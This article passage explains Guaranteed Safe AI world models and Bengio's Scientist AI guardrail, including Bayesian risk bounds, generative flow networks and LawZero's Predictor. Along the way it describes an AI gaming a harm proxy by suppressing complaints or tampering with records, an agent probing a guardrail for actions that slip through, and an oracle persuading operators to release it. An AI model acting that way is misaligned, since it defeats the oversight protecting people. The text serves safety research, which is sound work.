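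These proofs have a world model too, but a small one. Anthropic proved, for example, that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, if they run as a single thread on a RISC-V chip. The world model here is mainly a description of what each of the chip's instructions does. The chip's designers wrote that description before anyone built the chip, and manufacturers try to make the hardware match it.

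Even this model can be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. In the Rowhammer attack, a program reads the same rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighboring rows. A proof that assumes memory changes only when a program writes to it doesn't cover this attack.

Saxe (2026) points out in *Even superintelligent AI can’t just fix all the security bugs* that modern programs run as parts of systems spread across organisations that don't share their code. Saxe argues that nobody can verify such systems perfectly without dangerous simplifications, and that specifications never capture everything people want.

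No designer wrote the rules of a power grid or an epidemic in advance. Language models can produce a thousand candidate models of a grid in an afternoon and prove theorems about each one, but the proofs can't show which model describes the real grid. That requires observations, and faster computers don't make rare failures more frequent. AI has therefore made code much easier to check, but it has done far less to make world models easier to validate.

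Dalrymple and colleagues have three replies to the objection that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough. The best is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a written model at least lets regulators and critics see and challenge them. They also point out that a model can include uncertainty about itself, so that a less reliable model gives a weaker guarantee, but that helps only if someone can estimate how unreliable the model is. Finally, they argue that an AI able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably must be acting in a world predictable enough to model. This doesn't show that anyone could write that model in a form people can audit, because the AI might hold its accurate model in billions of weights, which would make it a level 1 model.

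### Modelling people

Many specifications involve people, who may be the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate, and say such a model would itself amount to a general AI. They propose treating human actions as Knightian choices, so the verifier must show that the system is safe whatever people do, within stated limits.

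The limits are hard to set. Suppose a worker can switch off the tunnel's pump. If the model lets the worker leave it off indefinitely, a flood is certain in the worst case and the guarantee is worthless. Assuming that the worker never touches the switch gives a strong guarantee, but one that is probably false. If an engineer fits a timer that restarts the pump after ten minutes, the model can correctly assume that the worker can't keep it off for longer than that. This approach suits machines whose controls engineers can design. It is much less help with an AI that advises millions of people, because nobody can restrict what they do with the advice in the same way.

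### Do variables mean what their names say?

Another objection applies even to models that people can read. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022) that much of a probabilistic model's apparent clarity comes from the labels on its variables. The mathematics does not ensure that a variable corresponds to the thing it is named after.

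In the poll from the first example, the program still returns 0.58 if someone renames `share` to `x17`. The variable represents support among the electorate only because the pollster drew respondents at random from the electorate. If the pollster had reached only people who answer calls from unknown numbers, `share` would represent support among those people, even though the program would be the same.

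This matters more when a language model writes the program and an AI acts on it. Suppose a world model for a hospital contains a variable called `patient_harmed` that was fitted to recorded complaints. A verifier might prove that an AI keeps the probability of `patient_harmed` below 1 in 10,000. The proof would only cover recorded complaints, so an AI could meet the specification by making it harder to complain.

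Dalrymple and colleagues warn of a closely related danger: a measurable stand-in for harm may track real harm well in ordinary conditions but stop doing so once an AI optimises for it. Their proposals include expert audits, tools that look for cases where two candidate specifications conflict, and cautious specifications that rule out more than necessary. In her thesis, Ammann likewise expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs, and the programme it describes funds tools to help people examine them.

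Such checks work best when people can measure the quantity independently. Seismologists could compare the locations that NET-VISA inferred with those from a much denser network of stations, so they had good evidence that its location variable referred to places on the Earth. A hospital could compare `patient_harmed` with a careful review of a random sample of its records, but reviewers would sometimes disagree about what counts as harm and could review only harm that had already happened.

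## Scientist AI: a distribution over theories as a safeguard

A guarantee based on a single world model is unreliable if that model is wrong. Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop Guaranteed Safe AI, has proposed keeping many theories of the world instead. An AI system would weight each theory by how well it explains the evidence, then use all of them to estimate the probability that an action will cause harm. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls this system Scientist AI because it would try to explain the world without pursuing goals in it.

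Scientist AI could serve as a research tool, but its main safety role is as a guardrail. Another AI proposes an action, Scientist AI estimates the risk, and the guardrail blocks the action if the risk exceeds a limit set by people.

Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to build the system. LawZero has received C$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

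### The world model and the inference machine

In the 2025 design, a world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions, such as how likely an action is to start a fire. Bengio and colleagues expected the theories to be explicit and mostly readable, like those of human science. The inference machine would be a neural network trained to approximate the right probabilities, because calculating them exactly would take far too long.

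Neither part of Scientist AI would receive rewards for what happens after it answers. Bengio and colleagues compare an AI trained on rewards to a bear cub that does tricks for fish but can take the fish once it is grown. Scientist AI's training objective has a single best solution, the correct probabilities given the data, so they expect more computing power to make its answers more accurate.

### Three theories about a pump

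Suppose an AI wants to run a pump at full power. The pump may be sound, have a worn seal or have a cracked casing, and it has just passed an inspection. With τ for a theory and D for the data, Bayes' rule gives each theory a posterior P(τ | D):

| Theory | Prior | Chance of passing the inspection | Prior × chance | Posterior | Chance of bursting at full power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 50% | 90% | 0.45 | 90% | 0.1% |
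| Worn seal | 30% | 10% | 0.03 | 6% | 1% |
| Cracked casing | 20% | 10% | 0.02 | 4% | 50% |

The fourth column adds up to 0.5, the marginal likelihood P(D), and dividing by it gives the posterior. The obvious estimate of the risk is the average over theories:

P(harm | action, D) = sum over τ of P(τ | D) × P(harm | action, τ)

Here that is 0.90 × 0.001 + 0.06 × 0.01 + 0.04 × 0.5, or about 2.2 per cent. A guardrail with a limit of 5 per cent would let the AI go ahead, even though the pump has a 50 per cent chance of bursting if the casing is cracked.

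Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, looked for a more cautious rule. They imagine a committee whose members each hold a different theory, one of which is correct. Averaging lets the majority outvote the member who is right. Always following the most worried member would be safe, but a member with an absurd theory could then block everything. Their compromise is to pick the theory with the largest value of

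P(τ | D) × P(harm | action, τ)

and use that theory's estimate of harm. The three products are 0.0009, 0.0006 and 0.02, so the guardrail picks the cracked casing, puts the risk at 50 per cent and blocks the action.

With enough data, this estimate is never below the true risk. If the observations are independent draws from one source, and the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero, its posterior eventually overtakes all the others. The theory the guardrail picks then has a posterior no larger than the true theory's but a product at least as large, so its estimate of harm must be at least as high. The proof doesn't establish how much data is enough.

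### A bound that holds at every step

An AI that acts also affects what it observes next, so its data are not independent. For this case, Bengio and colleagues count a theory as plausible if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and every more probable theory. The guardrail uses the highest estimate of harm from any plausible theory. If

α < δ × (prior of the true theory)

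then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk never exceeds that estimate at any time.

The proof applies the argument behind the flooded tunnel's certificate to the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior probability. The chance that this reciprocal ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ, so the true theory is unlikely to drop off the list of plausible theories.

In the pump example, every prior is at least 0.2, so a 99 per cent guarantee requires α below 0.002. The guardrail must then consider every theory with a posterior above 0.2 per cent. After a second independent inspection, the cracked-casing theory would still have a posterior of 0.5 per cent, and the guardrail would still block the action. After a third, the posterior would fall to 0.05 per cent, and the pump could run. With α at 0.05, the guardrail would have excluded the cracked-casing theory after the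 first inspection, but the guarantee would have been only 75 per cent.

Bengio and colleagues tested both cautious rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has some of ten possible features, and a hidden list determines which features pay. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible lists, few enough to compute the posterior exactly. The machine explodes if a single payout is too high, so an agent that seeks large payouts also risks an explosion.

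With a small α, the guardrail prevented nearly all explosions but blocked almost every action, so the agent earned little reward. With α close to 1, explosions were frequent. At values in between, the rule performed much like the simple average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when the limit on risk was 10 per cent per action, because 25 actions at that risk give a 93 per cent chance of an explosion.

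### Sampling theories with generative flow networks

Anything complicated has too many possible theories to list. There are about 2 × 10⁷² possible diagrams of cause and effect among just 20 variables. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose using amortised inference to produce theories in proportion to their posterior probability. One method for this is the generative flow network, which researchers at Bengio's institute in Montreal introduced in 2021.

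A generative flow network builds a theory one choice at a time. For a causal diagram, it starts with only the variables and adds arrows until it selects the option to stop. Training treats the choices as pipes carrying water. The amount entering each unfinished theory must equal the amount leaving it, and the amount reaching a finished theory must equal that theory's prior times its likelihood.

For the pump, the amounts reaching the three theories are 0.45, 0.03 and 0.02. If the network first chooses between "sound" and "faulty", it should send 0.45 of the total 0.5 to "sound", so it picks "sound" 90 per cent of the time. It should then split the remaining 0.05 between the seal and the casing in the ratio 60 to 40. This gives the three theories their correct posterior probabilities of 90, 6 and 4 per cent, without anyone having to calculate P(D) beforehand.

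Deleu, Góis and colleagues demonstrated this on causal diagrams in *Bayesian structure learning with generative flow networks* (2022). Five variables allow only 29,281 diagrams, few enough to compute the exact posterior, and the network's samples matched it closely. They also tested the method on simulated data with 20 variables and on real measurements of 11 proteins. These problems are small compared with a theory of a power grid. They were also convenient, because each diagram has a formula for its marginal likelihood, which most probabilistic programs lack.

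A generative flow network can also miss theories without warning. If it never builds the cracked-casing theory during training, it won't learn to give that theory the correct 4 per cent of the samples. Theories written as programs would also need protection against likelihood hacking, since the network would sample a theory too often if its likelihood were falsely high.

### From programs to statements in English

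LawZero's design changed considerably in 2026. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) describes the Predictor, a neural network that takes a statement in ordinary language and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the answer is 0.05.

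A second trained model, the Explainer, proposes other statements that might be relevant to the question. The Predictor estimates how likely each is to be true and averages over the possibilities. For the pump, the Explainer might propose "the casing is cracked". The Predictor might give this a probability of 4 per cent, and put the chance of a burst at 50 per cent if the casing is cracked and 0.16 per cent if it is not. The weighted average is again about 2.2 per cent. The user can see which statements were used to reach the answer. An overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues on LawZero's research page describes the pair as a generator held accountable by a neutral estimator.

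In the mathematics, theories are still programs. Each one determines how every variable depends on others and on chance, and the prior favours short programs. But the working system doesn't write these programs out, so people can read only a handful of statements and their probabilities. A user could still ask what would follow if the casing were intact by adding that condition to the question.

The new design loses the consistency of a probabilistic program, whose answers all come from one model. The Predictor might put the chance of a burst at 0.5 per cent when asked directly and at 2.2 per cent when its reasoning includes the casing. Training penalises such conflicts, but Bengio and colleagues accept that the Predictor will never represent a fully consistent distribution. On the Guaranteed Safe AI scale of world models, a generator of readable causal theories would be at level 2. The 2026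 Predictor seems closer to level 1, a trained black box, although it offers explanations.

### Facts and claims in the training data

Language models learn by predicting human text, so they may also learn to imitate people's aims and deceptions. LawZero wants to prevent this by labelling the training data. Direct measurements, proofs and the results of running code count as facts, and everything else counts as a claim someone made. For example, "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward" would be labelled as a claim that the Flat Earth Society made in 2025.

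For each claim in the data, the Explainer must include the claim's truth among the possible reasons someone made it. If hundreds of unconnected people write that a bridge has closed, the simplest explanation is that it has. The Predictor should therefore learn about the bridge as well as about what people write. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that honesty requires changing only the training objective and how the data are processed.

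That processing is a large task, and Bengio and colleagues specify what it must achieve but don't give an algorithm for it. They also don't want to start from an existing language model, because it may already have learned to imitate people. LawZero would therefore have to train a model from scratch, though they suggest that fine-tuning an existing one could still provide useful evidence about the method.

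No published experiment has tested the complete 2026 design. LawZero has shown that language models can detect when researchers disturb their internal activations, but this doesn't test the Predictor or its guardrail. LawZero (2026) plans to train and evaluate the main components at scale with computing resources that Nvidia donated in July 2026.

### The new guardrail

The 2026 guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how likely harm is if the system releases an answer, and how likely it is if the system withholds it. This replaces the earlier search for the most alarming plausible theory. If releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount, the system withholds it. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that it would, but also a 30 per cent chance that telling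 the user would lead to harm, so the system withholds the answer.

The same test can apply to actions. If the pump has a 0.1 per cent chance of bursting at normal power and 2.2 per cent at full power, the log-odds rise by about 3.1. A threshold of 2 would block the action, even though the guardrail uses the average. But that threshold would allow an action that raises the risk from 30 to 60 per cent, because the log-odds would rise by only about 1.3, so designers would probably want an absolute limit as well.

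### How rare are dangerous predictors?

Bengio and colleagues also try to show that training is unlikely to produce a Predictor that hides dangers. Their main safeguard is consequence invariance, a rule that training must never reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers. The Predictor may forecast those effects, but training doesn't reward it for making a prediction come true, the way a footballer who predicts defeat could by playing badly.

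Their theorem then says that, at every stage of training,

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

Possible Predictors are grouped by how well they score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share in a group.

They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Suppose a mental-health chatbot could seriously harm 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 critical replies to each. If one Predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of Predictors making all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

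Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. A neural network's errors often have a common cause. If one Predictor in 1,000 failed to recognise slow psychological harm, that failure alone could produce all 10,000 errors, and R would be closer to 1 in 1,000. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither R nor C can be calculated directly in practice. Finding many dangerous Predictors could show that R is too large, but finding none would not prove that it is small.

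### Approximate posteriors at finite computing power

All these bounds use probabilities that a real system can only approximate. If the network gave the cracked casing a posterior of 0.4 per cent instead of 4, the average risk would appear to be about 0.35 per cent. The cautious rule with α at 0.03 would also drop the theory, so one error can defeat both kinds of guardrail.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the network gets closer to the true posterior with more computing power, and that a guardrail can use wide safety margins and refuse to answer when its uncertainty is high. They add that an approximation error does not give the Predictor a goal of steering the world. That is a fair answer to the worry about hidden goals, but an unintended error can still burst the pump. A safety margin has to be larger than the error, and nobody has a method for bounding the error on every question. The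 hardness results of Dagum and Luby suggest that no fast method will work for all models.

### When the true theory is missing

The 2024 bounds assume that the true theory is on the list. If it isn't, the posterior settles on the theories whose predictions are closest to the observed data, and those theories may be wrong about a danger that has never occurred. For example, none of the three theories includes a fault in the pump's electrical supply.

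The 2026 design addresses this by allowing every theory that anyone could express in language, mathematics or code, but this makes the cautious bound hard to use. If the prior halves with each extra bit of length, a true theory 1,000 bits long has a prior of about 10⁻³⁰¹. α has to be smaller still, so the guardrail would have to consider almost every theory that the data haven't ruled out. In 2024 Bengio and colleagues suggested working with partial theories instead, much as people tell cautious stories about what might go wrong. The Explainer's statements are a step towards this, but they lack the 2024 guarantee.

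Including the true theory in the list of plausible theories may not be enough. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when someone records it. As long as the records are accurate, both fit the data equally well, however much data there is. If an AI then tampers with the records, the data will favour the wrong theory. With a small enough α, both theories stay on the list until the first failure. If the first theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt. The cautious rule therefore has an advantage over a single world model, in which someone has to choose one meaning of harm at the start.

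### Turning a predictor into an agent

Anyone with access to a good predictor can build an agent in two lines:

```
def act(goal, actions):
    return max(actions, key=lambda a: probability(goal, given=a))
```

Bengio and colleagues accept this. They want any goals to be written in ordinary code that people can inspect, and the guardrail to check each action. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), such an agent proposes to deploy a software patch and the Predictor forecasts the consequences. This makes the goal visible but doesn't stop someone from removing the guardrail, and the 2026 safety argument excludes deliberate misuse.

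An agent can also find the guardrail's mistakes by searching for actions that pass. If the guardrail wrongly approves one dangerous action in 1,000, an agent that tries 1,000 independent variations has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through. Bengio and colleagues listed these loopholes as an open problem in 2024. *AI Safety* recommends adding other, partly independent controls, which would help if they catch dangerous actions that the Predictor misses.

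A predictor might also influence people without any extra code. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) points out that an AI that only answers questions can still affect the world through its answers, for example by persuading its operators to release it. Among other solutions, the paper proposes letting the AI choose only from a short list of safe answers. The Explainer's statements leave more room for persuasion than a single probability, which leaves little. Consequence invariance is meant to remove any motive to persuade, but LawZero has not yet shown that a trained Predictor satisfies it.

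LawZero is now working on agents built around the Predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that the current safety case doesn't cover them.
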